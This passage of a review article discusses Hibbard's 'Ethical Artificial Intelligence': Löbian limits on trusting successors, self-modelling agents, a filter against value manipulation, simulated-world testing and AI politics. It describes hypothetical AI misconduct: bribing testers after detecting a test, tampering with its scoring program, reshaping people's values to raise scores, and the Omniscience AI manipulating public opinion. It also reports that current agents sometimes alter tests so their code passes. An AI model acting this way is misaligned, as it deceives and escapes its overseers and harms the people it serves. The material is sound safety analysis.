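If both agents use the same logical system, the first has to prove that its own system is trustworthy. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would therefore prove that 0 = 1. Because of this limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, an agent can prove trustworthy only a successor with a weaker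 logic than its own, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Loosening the requirement can cause the opposite problem. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found that naive ways of trusting a successor can let an agent put off an important task forever, because each version relies on a later one to do it.

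In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard replied that agents don't need ordinary arithmetic, which deals with infinitely many numbers. In a universe limited to about 10^120 bits, an agent has a finite number of possible observations, histories and programs. One can in principle settle any statement about a finite domain by checking every case. For example, an arithmetic might have only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with counting past 2 leading back to 0. To find out whether every number x has a partner y with x + y = 0, one can work out all nine sums. The statement is true, because 0 pairs with itself and 1 pairs with 2.

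The general procedure replaces each "for all" with a list of cases joined by "and", and each "there is" with a list of cases joined by "or". Simple calculation then shows whether the result is true or false, so the theory contains no contradictions and leaves nothing undecided. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because its proof requires statements about all possible proofs, coded as numbers, and a finite domain contains only some of the codes.

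The logic is sound, but the lists are too long to be practical. Hibbard estimates that the next trillion years allow for 10^124 bits of information and up to 2^(10^186) interaction histories, so a single statement beginning "for all histories" could expand into that many cases. A real agent would have to search for short proofs instead, and Hibbard accepts that it will often fail to find them. He sees this as a shortage of resources, which is a different kind of problem from the Löbian obstacle. In the 2014 paper, he calls inaccurate models and limited memory and speed the "more serious problems".

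But the shortage brings back much of the original difficulty. An agent needs a general reason to trust its successor because it can't check everything the successor might do. In Hibbard's finite theory, the agent can't state that all the successor's proofs are correct, for the same reason that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the theory. Instead, the agent would have to check the successor's behaviour in every possible history, which no computer could finish doing.

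Fallenstein and Soares argue that problems of self-reference matter beyond the particular logic they used. Later work at MIRI partly supports this. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers two programs that can read each other's code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than k characters, that the other will cooperate. Both cooperate when k is large enough, even though it might seem that neither would find a proof, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length.

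The limited resources of real computers alone therefore don't remove the effects of Löb's theorem. Critch's result doesn't contradict Hibbard's claim about finite domains, because Critch's programs reason in a system that includes ordinary arithmetic. It does mean that Hibbard's reply must depend on giving up ordinary arithmetic.

Another reason Hibbard preferred learning to proof was that any proof about the physical world must assume certain probabilities and that the agent's memory is intact. He also told Muehlhauser that he knew of no compelling AI system based on logical deduction, while systems based on statistical learning were already succeeding.

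### Learning what an upgrade is worth

The agents in the book's earlier chapters value an action by looking ahead through the futures it might lead to. They can't value a faster computer this way, because they would have to work out on their slow computer what the fast one would compute, and the world would change before they finished. Their equations also keep the environment model and the sets of possible actions and observations fixed, so they can't represent an agent gaining new senses and abilities or being damaged.

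Hibbard's self-modelling agent looks back instead:

1. For each past action, it adds up the utility of everything from that action until now, discounting later utility as before.
2. It rescales the total so that it can compare a recent action, with only a few steps after it, with an old one. If γ is 0.9 and utility has always been 0.5, every action gets a score of 5, whatever its age.
3. It lists its actions with their scores, and finds the program that best explains the list by the same rule that gives the environment model λ(h).
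4. It uses this program to predict the score of each action it could take next, and takes the one with the highest expected score.

Hibbard (2015) quotes an illustration that Benja Fallenstein of MIRI gave in an email exchange. If an agent's average score has risen each time it upgraded its hardware, a model far too small to simulate the upgraded agent can still predict that another upgrade will raise the score. Hibbard's own example is chess, where a program's rating is approximately related to how many moves ahead it searches. A programmer can use this relationship to predict how strong an improved program will be before building it.

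Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the framework is the formal counterpart of DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to play video games by estimating the score that would follow each action. In the simplest version, the self-modelling agent predicts scores from its actions alone, which Hibbard compares to learning an Atari game without seeing the screen. He then adds the agent's observations and uses the environment model to estimate which observation will follow the next action.

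The agent can't learn the value of an upgrade until it has had some, so Hibbard extends his two-agent design to three stages. The modelling agent runs in the first stage. In the second, the self-modelling agent takes over, and its designers force it to undergo upgrades and damage, protect itself and act at random, so that it learns how each affects its score. In the third stage, it chooses its own actions.

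The agent has good evidence only about changes similar to those it has tried. An upgrade that took it far beyond human ability would be unlike anything in its history. Designers also can't let it learn by experience that an action kills everyone, so for the worst outcomes it depends entirely on how well its model generalises.

### Keeping up with human values

The agent gets its utilities from the three-argument utility function, and the people whose values are used in that function have to be updated as humanity changes. If the agent scores all its past actions by the values of people at one moment, it will learn to serve those people. But its program keeps replacing their values with those of later people, so the agent has a reason to delete the part of the program that does this. Stuart Armstrong called such conflicts "motivated value selection", and Everitt and colleagues found the same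 problem in realistic agents that learn their values.

Hibbard's solution is to score each past action according to the people and the environment model as they were just before it. Because the scores then come from a series of updates, the program that best explains them has to include the updating procedure itself. The agent learns to predict scores that change as values change, so the updates no longer conflict with what it is trying to maximise.

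However, Hibbard saw that the agent might now gain by changing people. An action that makes people easier to please doesn't raise its own score, because it is judged by people as they were beforehand, but it does raise the scores of later actions. Since the agent chooses each action by that action's own predicted score, the incentive to change people looks weaker than Hibbard suggests. He adds a filter as a safeguard.

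For each past action, the agent calculates a difference, δ. This is the score that people at some later moment would give to everything since the action, minus the score that people just before the action would give to the same events. The events and the environment model are identical in both, so δ can differ from zero only if the people's values have changed. Hibbard offers designers a choice of three conditions:

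- Strict: δ is never above zero at any later moment.
- Average: the average of δ over all later moments is not above zero.
- Trend: a straight line through zero, fitted to δ over time, does not slope upwards.

An action that fails the chosen condition scores 0. The invented examples below have three later moments and use scores from 0 to 1.

| Action | Score from people before it | δ at later moments | Strict | Average | Trend |
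|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a clinic | 0.70 | 0, −0.02, −0.01 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Adds a contentment drug to the water | 0.30 | +0.60, +0.65, +0.65 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Holds a festival that people soon tire of | 0.60 | +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starts a slow propaganda campaign | 0.50 | −0.10, 0, +0.05 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Opens music schools | 0.60 | +0.05, +0.10, +0.15 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

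The trend condition detects the propaganda campaign because it weights later moments more heavily. The weighted sum is 1 × (−0.10) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.05 = +0.05, which is above zero.

The filter blocks the music schools for the same reason as the drug, since people who have learned to enjoy music value the schools more than people who haven't. This is awkward for Hibbard, who expects an advanced AI to educate people and hopes that education will bring their values closer to the common good. The filter also doesn't block actions that leave people harder to please.

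The filter also detects manipulation only after people's values have changed, so a campaign that takes ten years to change them passes for ten years. Until some past action has failed the condition, the agent has no example from which to learn that manipulation scores 0.

### Acting at random

Other agents may be able to predict an agent's actions. Hibbard studied this in 2008 with the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ. He proved that a player with enough computing power to learn an accurate model of its opponent will always win if the opponent follows a fixed procedure.

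He also ran experiments in which two programs used lookup tables to predict each other. The tables started at equal length, and each program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually got all the table space and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable. A player that chooses heads or tails with equal probability wins half its games against any opponent.

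The self-modelling agent can therefore also pick its action at random. When it learns from such choices, it records only that it chose at random, not which action came up. If a more powerful agent starts to predict it, the scores of its predictable actions fall, and it can learn that acting at random works better. It needs a private source of truly random numbers, and Hibbard calls its situation hopeless if it can keep nothing private.

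The method for mixing the actions is less convincing. For each action, the agent draws one of the scores that the action might get, with the probability of each score weighted by the score itself. It then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose action A always scores 0.6, while action B scores 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. The weighted probability of drawing 0.9 for B is 0.45/0.5, so the agent would choose B 90 per cent of the time, although A is better on average. The agent could learn to avoid acting at random when this turns out badly, but the rule would still give it a poor mixture of actions when it needed to be unpredictable.

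### Estimating the risk of failure

Hibbard concedes that he can't prove the self-modelling agent will preserve its designers' intention. Proposition 8.1 doesn't cover an agent that relies on approximations, learns values from the past, can be altered by its environment and sometimes acts at random. He claims only that no step in the design conflicts with what the agent learns to value, which makes the agent less likely to rewrite itself.

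Even so, an agent that learns to predict its own scores has something in common with the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. If tampering with the scoring program ever raised its scores, it could learn to tamper more. Hibbard doesn't let the agent choose actions that modify the program directly, but he admits that no simple filter can catch indirect ways of modifying it, such as building another agent to do it.

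He also supplies functions that check whether a borrowed computer is reliable, or whether a more efficient algorithm still does the same job. Calling these functions adds little to the length of the agent's models, because only the call is counted. Hibbard doesn't make the checks compulsory, because the agent might then find that it could raise its utility by removing them. He doesn't build in any rule for gathering resources or for self-protection either. A machine with a fixed rule to protect itself might treat people as threats and disable them as a precaution.

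Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argued in 2013 that building superhuman AI without a provably safe design risks disaster, though they thought the mathematics would be very difficult. Hibbard answers that nobody can prove how a machine will behave in a world whose physical laws are still unsettled. He proposes that designers estimate and reduce the probability of failure, for example by keeping the agent from acting until the estimated errors in its environment model and utility function fall below a threshold.

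His answer rules out absolute certainty, but a proof with stated assumptions would still show designers which ones to check. The threshold is also only as reliable as the estimate, and an estimate based on the agent's own model will miss whatever that model leaves out. Hibbard counts eight parts in his proposal and says that anything so complex is likely to contain errors, so he wants people to test a design before they use it.

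### Testing in a simulated world

Chapter 9 of the book returns to the subject of Hibbard's 2012 paper *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*. To test a proposed AI, the designers run the modelling agent's model as a simulated world and put the AI inside, with a utility function that refers only to the simulation. The AI acts until a fixed end time. Because the model is partly random, the designers run many simulations to sample possible futures.

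People look at the results only after the simulations have finished. Hibbard imagines a combination of Google Earth and Vis5D, his weather program, in which testers could move around the simulated planet, travel through time and compare several futures side by side. They could also calculate statistics on people's wealth, health and intelligence. He intends the simulations to show what kind of world the AI would try to bring about, though he doesn't expect accurate forecasts.

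An AI that cared about the real world might use the test to manipulate the people watching, so its utility function has to refer to the simulation. Even then, it might work out that it was in a test and write a message into the simulated world, promising to serve the testers in the real one if they changed the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore makes the testers wait until the end, when they can no longer do anything for the AI. He also argues that the AI won't behave well merely to be released, because nothing outside the simulation affects its utility.

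This argument holds if the AI's goals are exactly those in its utility function. An approximate agent might have learned slightly different goals, and a test that relies on the agent having the right motives can't fully check them. To use the AI after the test, designers would also have to redefine its utility function in terms of the real world. The AI would then have a reason to influence real people, which it didn't have during the test.

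The simulated world comes from the same kind of learned model that the AI would use to choose its actions, so a danger missing from the model would also be missing from the test. Testers could overlook a deception, just as the people rating possible futures could. The test could still expose serious mistakes in a utility function, such as one that led the AI to alter people's brains, if their effects showed up clearly in the simulated future.

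Hibbard notes that engineers test processor chips even after proving them correct, and chips are far simpler than a superhuman AI. He worries more about the testers than about an AI escaping. Even if the AI offered no bribe, they would know that it could make them rich or powerful if they let it out. The defence he trusts most is making the test results public.

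## Publication, politics and reception, 2014–2026

Hibbard posted the book to arXiv, a free online archive of scientific papers, on 5 November 2014 so that no publisher could price readers out, as had happened with his 2002 book. He kept revising it for a year. The ninth version appeared on 17 November 2015, but its title page still has the words "First Edition" and the date 5 March 2015. arXiv's abstract for versions 1 and 3 is much shorter than the final one. The last chapter mentions an open letter from 2015, so Hibbard must have written at least that passage after the first version.

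In the preface, Hibbard calls the book "only a snapshot of ongoing research" and promises more frequent updates on his web page. He thanks several specialists for corrections and suggestions, including Laurent Orseau, who helped invent the delusion box, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

### A companion told to maximise profits

The book's political argument begins in chapter 1 with a story in which everyone carries an electronic companion in a phone, clothing or jewellery. People use it to order food, direct the car, play chess or just talk. A corporation called Omniscience supplies all the companions and connects them to one central AI. From customers' conversations, the AI learns a model of society that covers who is friends with whom, who influences whom, and which ideas will spread.

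No person can understand this model, so the chief executive can't guide the AI the way a passenger guides a self-driving car, by telling it where to go. The executive instead tells it to maximise profits. A human manager would balance that order against norms such as not stealing. The AI gives weight to a law only as far as breaking it would cost money, so it will break the law whenever it expects to escape the penalty.

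Most of the harm Hibbard describes would be hard to notice, and it could happen without anyone at Omniscience having bad intentions. The AI might start a public movement against regulating AI, make people addicted to their companions, and create social pressure on anyone who doesn't have one. People had time to notice the damage from cars and fossil fuels and work out its cause, but they might never trace this damage to the AI. They would also be slow to blame a companion they had come to think of as a friend.

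In chapter 2, the executive tries adding "but don't harm anyone". The AI asks whether harm includes driving hard bargains, selling people things they don't need, or lobbying the government. It points out that too much generosity would bankrupt the company and harm the stockholders. To answer, the executive would have to understand the social model that was already too complicated.

Hibbard gives no evidence that more data and computing power would make the spread of ideas so predictable, and small accidents may determine which ones catch on. But Omniscience doesn't need perfect predictions, because a modest advantage over its opponents, repeated across billions of conversations, could be enough to change a law.

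### Intelligence as something to buy

Hibbard expected researchers to solve the technical problems of ethical AI. He thought a small group of people using AI to gain power over everyone else was more likely than a war between AI and humanity. He told Muehlhauser that he had considered the political risks the largest since his first paper on the subject in 2001.

Hibbard (2005) had already argued in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* that ethics rests on a social contract that has gradually moved towards equality. He thought intelligent machines threaten to reverse this trend, because members of society would no longer be roughly equal in intelligence. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of machines, since people can choose those motives but cannot change the competitive ones they themselves evolved with.

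Ten years later Hibbard put the point in statistical terms. IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so only about one person in 30,000 scores above 160. He told Muehlhauser that the sizes of trucks, ships, buildings and computers instead follow a power law, with many small ones and a few enormous ones. In one simple power law, one item in a million is at least a million times the minimum size. He expects intelligence to follow a power law too once people can manufacture brains, because wealthy people will buy intelligence and use it to become wealthier.

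The comparison is loose because test designers scale IQ scores to fit a normal curve, so the scores show how people rank, not how much intelligence each person has. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because a rich person can already buy a thousand times as many computers as a neighbour, though not a brain a thousand times as capable.

Hibbard thinks average people might not even be able to learn the languages that the most intelligent minds use. They would then lose any direct voice in public policy, which he calls "effectively the end of democracy". As a replacement, he suggests large AI systems whose utility functions take account of each person's values.

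### Whose values count

Such a system could replace democracy only if it counted everybody. The design in chapter 7 gives each person's rating of a possible future the same weight. In chapter 10, Hibbard shows how a private owner might change this, by giving each person d a weight c(d), with all the weights adding up to 1:

utility = Σ over d of c(d) × (d's rating of the future)

The weights might be proportional to the number of shares each person owns. Suppose one owner has 60 per cent of a company, another has 40 per cent, and a customer owns no shares. An action that raises the first owner's rating by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.1 changes the utility by 0.06 − 0.04 = +0.02. The AI would therefore choose this action over doing nothing, regardless of its effect on the customer. In the extreme case, one person has all the weight.

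The private version also leaves out the concave function that favoured people with low ratings, but everything else could stay the same. The methods that stop an AI from deluding itself or altering the people it serves would work as well for a dictator as for humanity, and they might make the dictator's AI more reliable. Hibbard admitted to Muehlhauser that the connection between the technical chapters and the chapter on politics is "weak".

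Even with equal weights, the AI has to know everyone well enough to predict how they would rate any conceivable future. In the preface, Hibbard calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it doesn't match his own somewhat libertarian political instincts. He defends it by arguing that intrusive AI is probably coming anyway, because people will accept surveillance in exchange for useful services and protection from crime. If so, he would rather be watched by an AI based on human values than by one like Omniscience. But a system with a detailed model of every person would also be very valuable to anyone who seized it.

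Hibbard suggests two ways of opting out. A person could refuse to talk to a surrogate agent but still let the modelling agent observe them. The AI would continue to count that person's values, though perhaps less accurately. Or a person could refuse all but incidental observation. The AI would then ignore their values, and they would have to rely on other people's compassion. Unlike a secret ballot, Hibbard's design doesn't let people vote while keeping their opinions fully private.

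### One AI or many

The libertarian alternative is to let every person or group have their own AI. Hibbard considers protecting outsiders by forbidding any action that lowers anybody's rating too far, or by adding ethical rules or measures of health. He doubts anyone could enforce such limits on many systems with conflicting goals. The systems might instead share their environment models and negotiate a common utility function, much as people cooperate in politics and trade, but he thinks the outcome is very hard to predict.

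A single AI would avoid this competition, but it would have absolute power over humanity, and the people in charge of it would be tempted to abuse that power. Limiting the world to one AI might also be impossible, since rival companies and countries might each build their own. Those barely able to build one might neglect safety in order to have a system at all. Hibbard calls the choice "a real dilemma" and does not resolve it.

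Hibbard cites psychology experiments to show that power corrupts. In these experiments, people with more power sought less information about others, and people from lower social classes were better at judging emotions. The experiments concern ordinary differences in status, so they are weak evidence about how someone would behave with absolute power. He also points out that small groups that took control of a society have often caused catastrophes, which is more relevant evidence. He acknowledges that some of the richest people devote their lives to helping the poorest.

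Military AI worries Hibbard for a similar reason. A ruler with an army of robots doesn't need the cooperation of human soldiers. He therefore thinks that in the long run a coup is a greater danger than targeting mistakes by robot weapons. An AI that served everyone's values would be unlikely to take part in a coup.

### Openness and regulation

As a remedy, Hibbard proposes treating the people who design and manage advanced AI as representatives of humanity, much as company directors represent shareholders. He wants the law to recognise this relationship. Representatives may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to make their decisions visible, so he also wants the public to have access to the design and management of AI.

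Openness carries a risk that Hibbard doesn't discuss, which is that anyone who obtained a complete design could run it with different weights on people's values. The public most needs to know whose values a working system counts, and people could in principle check this even if the developers didn't publish everything needed to build a copy.

Hibbard also expected regulation. He told Muehlhauser that it would be absurd for the United States to require licences for explosives and automatic weapons but leave AI beyond human level unregulated. However, he worried that lawyers working for AI companies, helped by the AI systems themselves, could produce laws too complicated for anyone else to follow. American financial legislation had already become much longer, from 37 pages in the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 to 848 in the Dodd–Frank bill of 2010.

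As a counterweight, Hibbard proposed public education, which he thought had worked for car safety. But this protection depends on public opinion, and the Omniscience AI is dangerous because it can change public opinion. Education would have to come early, before people grew attached to their companions. Hibbard recalled a lawyer saying at a conference that the legality of a new information technology depends on its popularity.

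### A purpose for AI

Hibbard mentions Bill Joy and Bill McKibben, who thought humanity should give up AI altogether, and says honest people can disagree about this. He personally favors going ahead because he hopes AI will help humanity learn why anything exists. He lay in bed wondering about this as a child, and neither Sunday school nor physics gave him an answer. He looks to AI for help since human brains evolved to understand their immediate surroundings and may be unable even to imagine the truth.

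Hibbard also expects AI to provide excellent entertainment, including better jokes, better trashy television, and films that viewers can enter as characters. He expects some people to lose themselves in it. He would rather see humanity explore space, look for other life and investigate the smallest particles, perhaps one day by focusing all the sun's energy on a single particle. He sees the technological singularity as the point at which only physical resources, and no longer a shortage of insights, limit the pace of discovery.

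None of this is in the utility function. An AI that followed Hibbard's equations would pursue discovery only to the extent that people gave high ratings to futures with more discovery. If most people preferred television, the AI would provide that instead. Hibbard presents chapter 11 as a hope, which his design would weigh equally with other people's preferences.

### Bostrom, MIRI and San Juan

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the best-known book on the dangers of AI at the time. It argued that an almost omnipotent superintelligence would follow human-level AI fairly soon, and that giving it a sense of morality was both urgent and very difficult. Hibbard cites Bostrom and notes that Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" refers to what Hibbard calls corrupting the reward generator. Hibbard spends much less time than Bostrom on how superintelligence might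 arise. He takes for granted that it will, generally defers to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and concentrates on which equations such a system should follow. The Omniscience story doesn't require a sudden leap in ability, since a company could build up its social model over many years.

In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, Davis (2015) objected in particular to Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research. Hibbard was also optimistic that machines could learn what people value, but he thought designers would still have to stop them from corrupting the reward generator.

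MIRI sought agents that could prove their successors trustworthy, while Hibbard relied on statistical learning and accepted some risk of failure. He still thought no organisation did more than MIRI to fund and carry out work on making AI ethical in general. He noted that MIRI depended mostly on charitable donations, and he wanted public funding as well.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that people there were concerned about unemployment and about technical risks like those in chapters 5 to 9 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, but much less about companies manipulating society through electronic companions or about wealth and intelligence reinforcing each other. He tried to persuade them that people would want close relationships with AI, and that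 this would make manipulation easier. He welcomed the institute's open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, which called for research on making AI robust and beneficial.

### Airbags before cars

Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, thought proposals like Hibbard's came too early. In a passage that Muehlhauser put to Hibbard, Littman compared them to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. He argued that safety has to suit its context, and that the context was still "absurdly speculative".

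Hibbard answered that the first car designers could have foreseen some dangers. They knew from carriage accidents that people travelling at speed get hurt, and they knew that concentrated fuel can burn or explode. Similarly, people know that a useful AI will have to learn a lot about individuals, and that nobody will be able to monitor everything it does. He added that people could fix cars after accidents because no car carries all of humanity, but that they might not get that chance with a powerful AI.

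This is a good reason to think about dangers early, but Littman was criticising the design of "specific mechanisms". Someone who knew that crashes injure people could have predicted the need for protection, but designing an airbag also requires knowing where the driver sits and how the car crumples. Hibbard also argues that his mathematics covers any agent able to choose among outcomes, but a description that general leaves out the details that a safety mechanism depends on.

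### Uptake and the systems of 2026

The book had little uptake, probably in part because Hibbard had already published much of the mathematics in separate papers, which other researchers could cite instead. For example, Everitt and colleagues discussed his result about agents that don't modify themselves, which came from his earlier paper on model-based utility functions. No evidence connects the book to how companies now build or test AI.

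Some of the book's warnings are now easier to compare with real systems. Hibbard expected companions like those of Omniscience within about 15 years, and conversational AI reached a huge audience sooner. By 2025, OpenAI was reporting hundreds of millions of weekly users, though many used its products for work rather than company. Several large firms compete for these users, so none has the position Hibbard imagined. A large audience alone doesn't show that a firm's AI is steering public opinion.

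Hibbard's concern about agents that pursue a measured score has a closer counterpart in today's AI agents, which sometimes cheat to get a good score, for example by altering the tests meant to check their code instead of fixing the code. But these agents are language models, which engineers first train to predict text and then reward for particular kinds of behaviour. A model may cheat because similar behaviour earned rewards during training, without calculating which action has the highest expected utility. Hibbard's agents go wrong because of an equation that their designers can read and correct. A finished language model contains no explicit utility function, so its designers have to infer from its behaviour or internal workings what it has learned to pursue.
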